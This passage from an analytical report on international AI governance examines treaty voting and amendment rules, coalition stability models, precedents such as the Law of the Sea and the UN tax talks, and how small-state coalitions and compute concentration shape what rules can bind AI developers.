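The last column depends on whether a treaty counts shares of the parties' total or of the world total. The old ozone rule used the parties' total, so if the largest state stays out, the next largest gains the veto. MARPOL uses the world total, so under tacit acceptance an absent state's share still counts toward the total but can't be used to object. Drafters who expect the United States to stay outside at first would want the MARPOL wording for objections and should avoid explicit acceptance, which would freeze the treaty until the United States joined. One-third of the parties could still block an amendment, whatever their shares.

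Weighted voting gives the United States even more control. All the other states together hold 25% of the votes, so the United States can block a decision alone at any quota above 25% and pass one alone at any quota up to 75%. With an ordinary two-thirds quota, the other members' votes would make no difference. At quotas above 75% and up to 85%, the United States would need either China or all the remaining states together. Just above 85%, it would need China, and the remaining states would have no influence.

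Basic votes, which are divided equally among the parties, would substantially dilute American voting power only if there were many of them. Suppose a treaty has 150 parties, distributes its other votes by compute, and requires two-thirds of the votes to make a decision. To remove the American veto, basic votes would have to exceed 56% of the total, ten times the IMF's proportion. The United States would then have little reason to join.

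#### The five states again

In the five-state example, when the reluctant state held 75% of the compute, a majority text of strength 60 that it did not join scored 15, while a consensus text scored 20.

That comparison leaves out market pressure. Suppose the parties make testing a condition of sale, and a fraction *m* of the reluctant state's compute comes under the rule because its companies want to sell in the parties' markets. The majority text then scores 60 × (0.25 + 0.75*m*), which passes the consensus score of 20 once *m* exceeds one-ninth. The majority therefore needs little leverage over those companies. In practice *m* may be close to 0 or 1, since a developer that tests a model for one large market has tested it for the others.

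Extending the example slightly shows why the reluctant state would distrust an adjustment clause. Suppose the treaty starts at 10, exactly the strength the state wants, but a majority may later raise it to 60. The state is 10 points from its preference with no treaty and would be 50 points away at 60. If it weighs these distances by their probability, it joins only if it thinks the chance of the increase is at most one in five. If the treaty starts at 15 instead, the limit falls to one in nine.

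A right to withdraw, an opt-out or a blocking share of the votes would ease a reluctant state's fear of being bound by decisions it opposes, but each weakens the majority's power over that state. Small states also can't be sure what a majority will decide, but they more often accept the risk because they have more to lose by staying outside. The United States can usually expect to do well without a treaty, so it can insist on a veto as a condition of joining.

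### Why large treaties tend to shrink

A treaty can lose members even if every state wants it in force. The economist Scott Barrett explained how in a 1994 paper on environmental agreements. In his model, no authority can force a state to join or stay, so a treaty lasts only if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

Suppose 150 identical states can each contribute to a common good, such as a safer pace of AI development. Each contribution gives every state a benefit of 1, and the contributor gives up 2.5. A state acting alone would lose 1.5, so it does nothing. If all 150 contributed, each would gain 147.5 (150 − 2.5).

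Members of a treaty choose what is best for them as a group. Three members would contribute, because each would receive 3 and give up 2.5, but two would not, because each would receive only 2 for the same contribution.

| Members | Gain from staying | Gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0, because the other two stop contributing |
| 4 | 1.5 | 3, because the other three continue |
| 10 | 7.5 | 9 |
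| 150 | 147.5 | 149 |

When an agreement has four or more members, a state that leaves saves 2.5 and loses only the benefit of 1 from its own contribution, so members leave until three remain. Each of the three stays because its departure would end the cooperation. An outsider gets 3 without contributing and would get 1.5 if it joined, so it stays out. The agreement ends up with three members whether the world has 15 states or 150.

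In general, the number of members is the smallest whole number at least as large as the cost divided by the benefit. If a contribution cost 19.5, twenty states would join, but each would gain only 0.5, compared with 130.5 under full cooperation. In this model, treaties attract many members only when the members gain very little by acting together.

The model fits some AI duties better than others. A government may test models for its own protection, and it needs no treaty if that protection justifies the expense. The problem arises for duties that burden a state more than they directly benefit it, such as pausing a training run while a rival continues. States also differ greatly. A treaty without the United States or China would lose much more than one 150th of the benefit, so either might stay in because its departure would visibly end the agreement, as the third member's would.

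A penalty of 1.5 on every non-member would keep everyone in, because a member gains 1.5 by leaving. The ozone treaty penalized non-members through trade. Under the London Amendment, parties had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties, and later exports to them, unless the non-party was complying anyway. Nearly every state eventually joined, but ozone was an easier case than most. The fund for developing countries also helped, and American officials had estimated that a phase-out would benefit the United States even if it acted alone.

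Trade penalties work only if enough members impose them. If an outsider loses 0.02 for each member that refuses to trade with it, the penalty reaches 1.5 only with 75 members. With fewer members the treaty unravels, and with more, outsiders want to join. Drafters can have the treaty enter into force only after 75 ratifications, so that no state bears its burdens before the penalty works, but requiring that many ratifications makes a long delay more likely.

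### The Law of the Sea, 1982 and 1994

In April 1982 the Law of the Sea conference adopted a treaty with binding rules by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States, the state with the most money and technology, voted against it because of the part on deep seabed mining, which set up an international authority, limited production and obliged companies to share their technology.

President Reagan publicly objected that amendments to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea could enter into force for the United States without its approval. Under Article 155, a review conference could eventually adopt new seabed mining rules by a vote of three-quarters of the parties, and these would bind all parties once three-quarters had ratified them. Reagan also wanted a decision-making role that reflected American interests.

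Most other industrial countries stayed out too. By late 1993 the treaty had the 60 ratifications it needed, almost all from developing countries, and was due to enter into force a year later. The new authority would have had few members able to pay for it and hardly any with companies able to mine.

In July 1994 the General Assembly adopted an agreement that rewrote the mining rules, by 121 votes to none with 7 abstentions. It dropped the production limits, compulsory technology transfer and the review conference's power to bind a minority. In the authority's 36-member Council, decisions of substance still need a two-thirds vote if consensus fails, but a majority of any one chamber can now block them. Large consumers of the minerals, the main investors and the main exporters each have a chamber of four, and developing countries have a larger one.

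The agreement reserves a seat among the consumers for the largest economy of 1994, which would be the United States if it joins. It would need two allies in its chamber to block a Council decision. It could block financial decisions alone, because the Council acts on recommendations from a finance committee that decides by consensus and reserves places for the largest contributors.

The 1994 agreement itself treated silence as consent. Many states that had already ratified the 1982 treaty could sign under a simplified procedure, which bound them a year after adoption unless they notified the UN otherwise. Developing countries that had won the vote in 1982 accepted the revision within months.

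Germany, Japan, Britain and France then joined, and the treaty now has about 170 parties. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate never voted on it. Forethought suggests that the United States stayed out because the other states would not agree to weighted voting. The record poorly supports that explanation, since the Clinton administration had accepted the chambers and asked the Senate to approve them. In 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up mining permits under American law, including for areas outside national waters.

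Majority voting produced lasting law where the United States liked the rules. In 1983 Reagan announced that it would follow the navigation rules in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea as custom, even though it had rejected the treaty. On seabed mining, the majority had to give way to get the participation it needed. Weak metal prices and the end of the Cold War also made it easier to concede, because nobody was mining and the expected revenue had shrunk. The seabed rules could stay unsettled for twelve years without harm because the industry did not yet exist, but an AI treaty would have less time for such a correction.

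### An agreement between two states

The United States and China can also bypass larger forums and deal directly with each other. During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September 2026, the two governments set up a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI) and agreed to create a channel for communicating about incidents. The next exchange was due by November, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an Indian commentary. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and vice premier He Lifeng had prepared for these agreements in about eight hours of talks in New York.

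Either the United States or China could block a bilateral agreement, but one that both accepted would cover 90% of the compute. If the United States is the reluctant state that accepts 20 at most, and China accepts at least as much, their agreement could score 20 × 0.9, or 18. That is nearly as good as a consensus treaty among all five states and better than a majority treaty without the United States. Two states can also monitor each other more easily than 150 can, and each knows that its own breach may end the other's restraint.

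The September agreement is far below 20. It promises discussion and a telephone line. The Tribune points out that the two sides have no shared definition of an AI incident, whereas both users of the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow knew what a nuclear incident looked like. In *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?* (2026), Lee Jae-min, a law professor in Seoul, argues that emergency measures may be the minimum common ground available while a wider agreement takes years. Both views are reasonable. A channel without an agreed trigger could still help officials during a crisis, but neither side would breach an obligation by staying silent.

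Analysts disagree about what the United States and China should try next. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would not depend on trust. Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain*, considers a full treaty too ambitious while the two governments disagree about the most serious risks. He also warns that an agreement limited to today's common ground could become obsolete as the technology changes. A clause for regular adjustments would address his second concern, but both governments would have to agree to each adjustment, so the clause could only set a timetable for renegotiation.

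Other governments have reason to worry about a successful deal between Washington and Beijing. The Tribune warns that a dialogue on strategic stability could turn into an effort to set rules for everyone else. The Security Council gives the two governments a legal way to do so. If they agreed on a duty to keep dangerous models from terrorists, they could propose it there. They would need seven more votes and no veto from Britain, France or Russia, and the result would bind states that had no part in writing it. Resolution 1540 started similarly, as a draft the permanent members negotiated among themselves before most other states saw it.

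### The rules behind proposals for a new body

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is Norway's model for the institution in the September 2026 appeal. Its 35-member board reserves seats for the members most advanced in nuclear technology and usually decides by simple majority. In February 2006 the board voted 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, which later imposed sanctions. If the United States or China had signed an inspection agreement, an AI agency on this model could find it in breach by majority vote. The case would then go to the Security Council, where the accused state could veto any sanctions.

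In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (2026), Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and Beatrice Walton call for urgent international legal efforts in response to AI executives' own warnings. If such efforts led to a treaty, its drafters would have to choose among the devices above. Experience with the Law of the Sea suggests that they should agree on the amendment rule with the largest states before a vote on the text.

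Trager (2026), who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, thinks a binding treaty on the pace of AI development is out of reach for now. In *Foreign Affairs* he proposes a standards body that governments could found within months through a summit or ministerial declaration. Members would jointly adopt safety standards, such as outside evaluation of models and strict supervision of AI that builds its own successors, and write them into national law. The body would certify countries that met the standards but would not send inspectors into companies. Members could refuse to buy AI services from countries that fell short, or to sell them chips and other inputs.

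His model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering. The G7 founded it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. It has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards, largely because banks avoid countries on its grey and black lists. The FATF adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the 2001 attacks.

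The members of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a small group, set rules by consensus, and market pressure pushes other countries to follow them. This is the opposite of a majority binding a minority. The process is fast because the rules need no ratification, and it can reach governments that never agreed to them, although those governments remain legally free to refuse.

| Proposal | Who decides, and how | What the United States or China could block |
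|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue | Both, by agreement | Everything |
| Agency like the IAEA | A board, mostly by simple majority | Inspections at home, by not signing an agreement, and any sanctions, by veto |
| Trager's standards body, if it follows FATF | Members, by consensus | Every standard once it is a member, and none while it is outside |

The comparison with finance is weak because American power backs the FATF's system. Banks respect its lists partly because they fear losing access to dollars. An AI body without the United States would need its own source of pressure. Trager suggests using chipmakers' need for Dutch lithography machines, German optics, South Korean memory, and materials from Japan and Taiwan. But these governments depend on the United States for security or trade, so it is hard to imagine Taiwan, for example, refusing to supply American companies. The shipping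 talks also showed how readily Washington threatens tariffs to oppose an international scheme.

Trager expects the United States and China to join, especially if their trading partners do. If the United States helps write the first standards, consensus keeps them no stricter than it will accept, which is 20 in the five-state example. If the other four states write them first, they can set them as high as 80, and a state that joined later could not weaken them without the founders' agreement. The United States would then join only if exclusion hurt it more than compliance, so the founders would have to restrict trade with their largest supplier of AI before they knew whether it would join.

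## What coalitions of small and vulnerable states can change

Small and poor states mostly negotiate in groups. The largest is the Group of 77, which has 134 members, usually speaks together with China and holds more than two-thirds of the votes in the UN General Assembly. The African Group coordinates 54 states. The Alliance of Small Island States has brought together small island and low-lying coastal states to work on climate since 1990, and has 39 members. The Forum of Small States, which Singapore helped start in 1992, has 108 members, both rich and poor, according to the *AI Playbook for Small States* (2024) from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator.

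A coalition can vote as a bloc, supply the people who chair talks and write drafts, put a subject on the agenda, make moral or legal claims, or withhold its agreement until it gets money or access. States have used these methods on AI for only two or three years, so the longer campaigns on climate and tax give better evidence of what the methods can achieve.

### The island states and the 1.5°C goal

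At the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009, most large emitters wanted to limit global warming to 2°C. The island states, some of which lie only a few metres above the sea, asked for 1.5°C, and more than 100 countries backed them. The leaders who wrote the Copenhagen Accord kept 2°C but promised to consider 1.5°C in a review by 2015. Scientists and delegates carried out that review from 2013 and concluded that 2°C was not safe and that less warming would be better.

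At the Paris conference in December 2015, Tony de Brum, foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, gathered a High Ambition Coalition that included the EU, many African, Caribbean and Pacific states and, in the last days, the United States. Rich countries joined partly to gain allies among developing countries in their bargaining with China and India. Article 2 of the Paris Agreement sets the aim of holding warming "well below" 2°C and pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5°C.

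Article 4 obliges each party to prepare and publish a series of national targets and to pursue domestic measures aimed at meeting them. Each government chooses its own target, and missing it is not in itself a breach. The agreement does not require any state to cut its emissions by the amount needed to limit warming to 1.5°C. The islands also made a concession to get the 1.5°C wording. At American insistence, the conference recorded that the article on loss and damage, meaning harm that countries can no longer prevent, gives no basis for liability or compensation.

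The 1.5°C goal affected emitters mainly through a 2018 report that the Paris conference had invited the UN's climate science panel to write. The panel found that meeting the goal would require carbon dioxide emissions to reach net zero around 2050. The UK wrote a 2050 net-zero target into law the next year, on official advice that drew on the report, and many other governments adopted similar targets. Even so, the UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that existing policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century. Cheaper solar panels and batteries also explain part of emitters' progress.

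In 1991 Vanuatu proposed, on behalf of the island states, that rich countries finance an insurance scheme for damage from rising seas. Governments did not agree to create a loss and damage fund until 2022, at a conference in Egypt where the Group of 77 stayed united. Pakistan chaired the group that year, and floods had devastated the country a few months earlier. By 2025 donors had pledged less than $1 billion to the fund, all of it voluntary.

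A small delegation can also easily lose its veto by being absent when a decision is adopted. In Dubai in December 2023, the conference president declared the main decision adopted while the island delegates were still outside the room agreeing on their position. Anne Rasmussen of Samoa, their lead negotiator, protested afterwards and received a standing ovation, but the text did not change.

### An opinion from the International Court of Justice

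In 2019 a group of law students at the University of the South Pacific proposed asking the International Court of Justice (ICJ) what states owe one another on climate change. Vanuatu, with about 300,000 people, took up the idea. Article 96 of the UN Charter lets the General Assembly request an advisory opinion on any legal question. Vanuatu worked on the wording with a core group of 18 states and found 132 co-sponsors. With a majority certain, no state asked for a vote, and the Assembly adopted the request in March 2023.

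The Court answered unanimously in July 2025. It held that customary law requires states to prevent significant harm to the environment, so a state that leaves the Paris Agreement still has obligations. This rejected the argument of several large emitters that the climate treaties alone defined their duties. The Court treated 1.5°C as the parties' agreed temperature goal and said that each party's national targets must reflect its highest possible ambition. It also said that a state may be responsible for failing to regulate companies under its jurisdiction.

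The opinion binds no state, although national judges can rely on it. The Court did not find any particular state in breach or set a figure for any state's emissions. A state seeking compensation would still have to prove a sufficiently direct and certain link between the breach and its losses. It would also need a court with jurisdiction. Of the Security Council's five permanent members, only the UK accepts the ICJ's jurisdiction in general.

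Two states took a similar step without a vote in the General Assembly. In 2021 Antigua and Barbuda and Tuvalu signed a treaty founding a commission of small island states that can request advisory opinions from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. At the commission's request, the tribunal advised in 2024 that greenhouse gas emissions count as marine pollution, so parties to the Law of the Sea convention must take all necessary measures to control them.

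A coalition could ask the ICJ a comparable question about AI, such as what a state owes others when a model built on its territory causes serious damage abroad. Neither the United States nor China could veto the request. However, the Court would have much less law and science to draw on than it did on climate, where it had three decades of treaties and scientific assessments. The UN panel on AI has published one preliminary report. If states asked too early, they might get a vague answer, which the home states of large developers could quote for years.

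### How the African Group moved tax talks to the UN

The rules for taxing multinational companies divide profits between the country where a company is based and the countries where it does business. Rich states have written most of these rules, lately through the OECD. *Africa is writing the global tax rules* (Waris, 2026), a column in favour of the UN tax talks, cites OECD figures showing that African governments collect about $16 in tax for every $100 their economies produce, compared with about $34 in most wealthy countries.

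In 2022 the African Group secured an uncontested resolution asking the UN Secretary-General for a report on options for international tax cooperation. A year later it asked the General Assembly's economic committee to start work on a tax treaty. The committee rejected a British amendment by 107 votes to 55, with 16 abstentions, according to VATupdate's *UN Second Committee approves draft resolutions on international tax cooperation* (2023). It then approved the African text over the objections of most rich countries.

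| Committee vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023: begin work on a convention | 125 | 48 | 9 |
| November 2024: keep paragraph 2 of the next text | 119 | 48 | 5 |
| November 2024: keep paragraph 5, which did not mention consensus | 121 | 47 | 5 |
| November 2024: approve the whole text, with the terms of reference for the talks | 125 | 9 | 46 |

The number of states voting no fell from 48 to nine in a year, but the opponents had hardly changed their minds. At the 2024 meeting where nine states voted against the text, 48 and 47 voted against two of its paragraphs, according to the United Nations' *Concluding Its Session, Second Committee Approves 4 Resolutions, 2 Decisions*. Most of these opponents then abstained on the whole text, which kept them in the talks without endorsing the terms. Some states in the majority had reservations too. Singapore voted in favour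 but warned that collectively agreed solutions would work better. The Bahamas, whose second-largest industry is financial services, also supported the text and asked that the treaty reflect the views of developing countries.

Governments still had to decide how the committee negotiating the UN tax convention would make decisions, and this dispute dominated its first session in February 2025, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–6 February 2025* (2025). The African Group wanted a simple majority and the EU wanted consensus. Norway and Mexico proposed deciding matters of substance by a two-thirds majority if efforts to reach consensus failed, as Global Alliance for Tax Justice's *TJNA updates from the organizational session of the intergovernmental negotiating committee* reports. The UK, France, Italy, Malta and the Czech Republic tried to require consensus and lost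 by a wide margin, according to *An important step forward for UN Tax Convention negotiations* by Eurodad, a network that campaigns for the treaty.

Under the compromise, delegates first seek consensus. If that fails, a simple majority can decide on the convention, while substantive matters in its protocols need a two-thirds majority (EY, 2025). ICTD's *A decision on decision making and no disputes on dispute resolution* notes that several members of the Group of 77 outside Africa had not supported a simple majority and had pushed for a compromise. It adds that the two-thirds rule may help to protect the African Group. With 54 votes, the African Group can block a protocol if fewer than 162 states vote yes or no.

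The United States left the talks on the first day of that session and invited others to follow, but none did. The EU had warned in 2024 that simple-majority decisions would leave its members unable to take part, as IISD's *UNGA establishes negotiating committee for framework convention on international tax cooperation* reports. The EU stayed anyway, because the majority could write a treaty without it. By February 2026 every UN member except the United States was still negotiating, according to Eurodad's *Momentum builds in UN Tax Convention negotiations*.

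The United States used its influence outside the UN. In June 2025, after Washington threatened a retaliatory tax on foreign investors, the G7 agreed to exempt US-based multinationals from rules in the OECD's minimum-tax deal that would have let other countries top up those companies' tax bills. Washington then dropped the threatened tax. The US, with its large market, won this exemption within months, while the 125 votes the African Group won at the UN had so far led only to a committee.

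The committee had a full draft treaty by September 2026. While drafting it, negotiators softened a link between fossil fuel profits and climate damage and removed a global register of assets, according to National Herald's *Fossil fuel firms may face global climate tax under proposed UN framework*. Jamaica argued for firmer wording after a hurricane that, by its account, cost the equivalent of 40% of its GDP. One planned protocol would cover cross-border digital services, which could include subscriptions to AI models. Lyla Latif, a Kenyan tax lawyer, explains in taz's *Juristin über UN-Steuerverhandlungen* that the UN approach would tax companies where their users are, whereas the OECD rules depend on a fixed place of business in the country.

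The sixth session opened in Nairobi on 30 November 2026, and the General Assembly is due to vote on the treaty in September 2027. A simple majority will be enough, which is well within the reach of developing countries, according to Valori's *Una Cop sulla cooperazione fiscale?* The article also reports a warning from experts about a tax jungle, in which southern and northern states apply different rules and companies refuse to follow the new ones. The treaty will bind only states that ratify it. The African Group now wants future decisions by the parties to be made by simple majority as well, according to Pinner's *Africa Wants Majority Voting For Future UN Tax Pact Decisions* (2026). That would give rich states more reason to stay out of the treaty, as they stayed out of the Law of the Sea convention when its review clause let a majority bind them.

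### The Group of 77 on AI

The Group of 77 has not used its majority on AI the way the African Group used it on tax. In the negotiations that created the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue in 2025, it accepted two bodies with no decision-making power in return for a text that passed without a vote. That consensus ended less than six months later, when the United States demanded a vote on the panel's members and denounced both bodies. The bloc could have pressed for the stronger "Plenary on AI" in the earlier draft and probably won a vote, but it might then have lost European support. The panel and the Dialogue need that support more than a tax treaty with majority rule does, because nobody has to attend them.

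Governments outside the bloc cannot easily use its majority to pass their own proposals. When Russia brought an AI draft to a vote in November 2026, at least 55 of the bloc's 134 members did not vote yes. EconoTimes lists Paraguay among the states that voted no, and Zambia abstained. Zambia co-chairs a UN group of friends on AI capacity-building with China, according to the Zambia Mission to the UN's *Zambia Reaffirms Commitment to Inclusive AI Capacity-Building at UN Event* (2026), but it did not join China in supporting the draft.

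The tax campaign also shows how long it takes to turn a majority into a treaty. The African Group's first resolution came in 2022, and the final vote is due in 2027. If developing countries used the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact to start the same process for AI, a treaty text might be ready around 2032, and states would then have to ratify it.

### Chairs and facilitators

The president of the General Assembly usually appoints two ambassadors to lead a negotiation, often one from a developing country and one from a richer country. The pairs were Costa Rica and Spain for the 2025 resolution and El Salvador and Estonia for the first Dialogue. In October, the president appointed the ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis, a Caribbean state with fewer than 50,000 people, as the 2027 chairs, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

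Facilitators write the draft and decide which objections to accommodate, but they need every large group to accept the result. The proposed AI plenary was dropped from the draft while Costa Rica and Spain were facilitators. It is hard to identify a provision they kept against the wishes of a major power, and other facilitators would probably have produced a similar text.

The chairs of the first Dialogue had more freedom because governments did not negotiate their summary. They identified four areas of emerging agreement, reproduced in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*: AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. The first two call for building capacity. None of the four deals with testing the most capable models, although safety was one of the meeting's four themes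 and Guterres had asked for common baselines for frontier systems in his opening speech.

The chairs decided what counted as agreement, and Russia could quote their wording in its own draft, although delegations may simply have agreed less about safety.

Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, see the choice of El Salvador and Estonia to chair the Dialogue as an effort to move the discussion away from the usual Western states. A chair can influence the record of a meeting but cannot give the meeting powers that the General Assembly withheld.

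### Capacity-building as a demand

Before the first Dialogue, the UN received more than 1,500 written submissions. According to the UN's account, carried by IT-Online, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Capacity-building here means developing the skills, data, computing power and institutions that let a country use, shape and regulate AI. The South Centre, a research body that developing countries run jointly, calls AI "first and foremost a development issue" in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) and warns of dependence on foreign systems trained on countries' own data.

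This demand has shaped nearly every UN text on AI and has produced some new institutions. In December 2025 the General Assembly asked UN agencies to map what they offer. Officials presented the first results in Geneva, covering 623 initiatives, of which only 87 involved more than one UN body. The agencies had produced far more tools and research papers than training, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. More than 20 governments have nominated centres for a network on capacity-building.

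Very little money has followed. Guterres proposed a $3 billion fund in February 2026, according to The Tribune's *AI future can't be dictated by a few countries or billionaires* (2026), and in July he was still preparing recommendations for the Assembly. At the opening session, transcribed in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, he put private investment in AI infrastructure in 2025 at nearly half a trillion dollars. His fund would be about 0.6% of that. Shared equally among the Group of 77, it would give each member a one-time payment of roughly $22 million.

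Some critics think the demand is partly mistaken. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, argues that spreading AI quickly in poorer countries depends on investment and infrastructure from the large companies whose power the panel criticises. The demand may also meet so little resistance because a developer that trains officials and sells them access gains customers without accepting any duty to test its models or admit inspectors. But countries with no engineers of their own could hardly judge a safety test or negotiate a good contract. Aid for regulators would answer the criticism better than aid for buying services.

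### The cost of taking part

Delegations from 163 countries attended the Dialogue in Geneva, so 30 UN members did not attend. Over 40 countries had joined the early consultations by February, when officials were still discussing the format and agenda, according to the United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026). Governments asked for hybrid meetings so that specialists could join from their capitals.

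The political scientist Diana Panke surveyed and interviewed UN diplomats for her 2013 book *Unequal Actors in Equalising Institutions* and found that states with small missions took part in fewer negotiations, although they could compensate by concentrating on a few subjects and sharing work through regional groups. The 2027 calendar will make that difficult. A foreign ministry that wants to follow AI must cover the New York Dialogue on 3 and 4 May, the Swiss summit in June and two sessions on autonomous weapons in Geneva. Many of the same ministries will also send people to three more rounds of tax talks in the first half of the year.

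The UN has scheduled the 2027 Dialogue back-to-back with an annual forum on science and technology, which saves some delegates a trip. Zambia abstained in November because travel funding was missing, but providing it would not cost much. If flights and lodging cost $5,000 a person, two officials from each of 100 countries could attend for about $1 million. A few donors could pay that without a vote on the UN budget.

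Small states also prepare together. The Forum of Small States published its AI playbook on the day the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact. allAfrica reports that all 108 members of the forum's digital arm contributed. The playbook collects their experience with adopting and governing AI, which helps very small ministries but does not commit the members to a common position. UNDP's *Small States, Big Signals*, published in July 2026, similarly draws on work in eleven countries and territories and does not propose a universal model. The 108 members are a majority of the UN, but their interests differ widely and the forum does not vote as a bloc.

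### What the campaigns changed

| Campaign | Wording | Institutions | Money | Conduct of powerful states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Island states on 1.5°C | A goal in the Paris Agreement | A scientific report; later, with the Group of 77, a loss and damage fund | Under $1 billion pledged | Some net-zero laws, but policies still far from 1.5°C |
| Vanuatu's request to the ICJ | A unanimous statement of states' duties | None | None | Too early to judge |
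| African Group on tax | A full draft treaty | A UN negotiating committee that can vote | None yet | Most rich states negotiate; the United States left |
| Group of 77 on the AI panel and Dialogue | Inclusion of developing countries as an aim | Two bodies that cannot make rules | No secured funds for delegates | No visible change |
| Developing countries on AI capacity | Two of the co-chairs' four points | A catalogue of UN programmes and a network of centres | A $3 billion fund proposed | No visible change |

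A majority in the General Assembly can decide the UN's wording and create UN institutions, but each government controls its own spending and laws. The 1.5°C goal led some governments to change their laws because parliaments, advisers and campaigners could measure national policy against a number. The AI texts that developing countries have won contain no comparable number. A coalition could try to supply one, such as a compute threshold above which every state should require outside testing. Even if the threshold were not binding, campaigners in the United States or Europe could measure their governments' policies against it.

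### Pax Silica, Shanghai and the price of a vote

Governments that act together in the UN also negotiate separately for chips and investment. Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain initiative, began in December 2025 with seven members. By the end of its June 2026 summit it had 24, including Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama. Paraguay became the 26th in October, offering its hydropower and critical minerals, according to The Rio Times' *Paraguay Joins US AI Pact as Member No. 26* (2026).

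Costa Rica had helped write the resolution on the UN panel, which the United States opposed. El Salvador joined Pax Silica less than two weeks before it chaired the Dialogue. Infobae's *El Salvador firma acuerdo internacional para potenciar la inteligencia artificial* (2026) reported that Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, said the future of AI would belong to whoever builds first, not whoever regulates first. In the joint statement from the June summit, governments promised to promote regulation favourable to innovation, according to Vanguardia's *Argentina, El Salvador, Chile, Costa Rica y Panamá se unen*. El Salvador's vice-president, Félix Ulloa, then told the Dialogue in Geneva that joining Pax Silica showed his country's commitment to open and responsible governance.

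The two positions do not conflict legally, because Pax Silica is a political declaration and the Dialogue cannot make rules. They could conflict if the UN proposed a duty that Washington opposed. El Salvador would then have to weigh a UN text against access to American technology, which is the more tangible of the two. According to Tanner and colleagues, the first project under the State Department's new fund is due to begin as a pilot with Panama's ports and customs, and is worth up to $50 million in a single agreement. That ceiling is more than twice an equal share of the fund Guterres proposed.

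The Shanghai organisation draws other members of the Group of 77 in the opposite direction. China's offer is closer to what the bloc asks for at the UN, and each member of the organisation has a vote on how it spends its money. Either offer can weaken a coalition without being corrupt. Paraguay voted with the United States against the AI panel's members eight months before it joined Pax Silica, so it probably joined because of an existing alignment.

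Small, separate offers to individual governments can defeat a text that would benefit them all. Suppose 100 states each expect a benefit of 1 from a UN text that needs 90 votes, and a large state offers 0.2 to any government that abstains. Each government may expect the text to pass without its vote, which would leave it with 1.2 if it accepts. If eleven accept, the text fails. Those eleven have 0.2 each, the other 89 have nothing, and the large state has spent 2.2 to prevent a total gain of 100.

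A bloc whose members agree on a position first and vote together, as most of the African Group did on tax, can ask for more than its members could get separately. The next chance to do this on AI is the New York Dialogue in May 2027, where the chairs will need something close to consensus for their common understandings. Developing countries could refuse to agree without travel money and a first payment into the AI fund. This might persuade the EU, South Korea or China, which want the Dialogue to succeed. It would give the coalition no leverage over the United States, which has the most compute and would lose nothing if the Dialogue failed.

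## From a state's promise to a developer's legal duty

The forums covered so far can bind states at most, but private companies train the most capable models. An international rule reaches a developer only through a government with authority over the company, its data centres, its customers or its suppliers.

### Who controls the computing power

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) found that, of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, private and public, 75% was located in the United States and 15% in China. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found the same shares in a dataset they built mostly from public records. They estimated that it covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, but thought the distribution was broadly representative. They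 also warned that a machine's location does not show who uses it, because many owners rent out capacity remotely.

Ownership of AI compute is about as concentrated as its location. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chip purchases, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. In China, the large owners include Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the state telecoms companies.

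Some of the companies that use the compute are different ones. The table gives estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), in units equal to one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 | 90% range | Main source of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Parent company |
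| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Parent company |
| SpaceX (xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Own data centres |

All five developers are American. The UN panel counted 59 notable AI models from US institutions in 2025, 35 from Chinese ones and 13 from the rest of the world. Of all these models, 91% came from private companies.

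More than one government can have authority over the same training run. OpenAI has planned a large data centre in Abu Dhabi with the Emirati company G42. The United Arab Emirates, which signed the September 2026 appeal for mandatory tests, could make outside testing a condition of using the site. But OpenAI is American and the chips arrive under American export licences, so the US government could stop the project if it disliked the condition.

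### Five links between a treaty and a company

An international rule becomes a company's legal duty in five steps. The company's home state consents to the treaty, its legislature writes the duty into national law, a regulator takes responsibility for it, inspectors check whether companies comply, and a court or agency can punish a breach.

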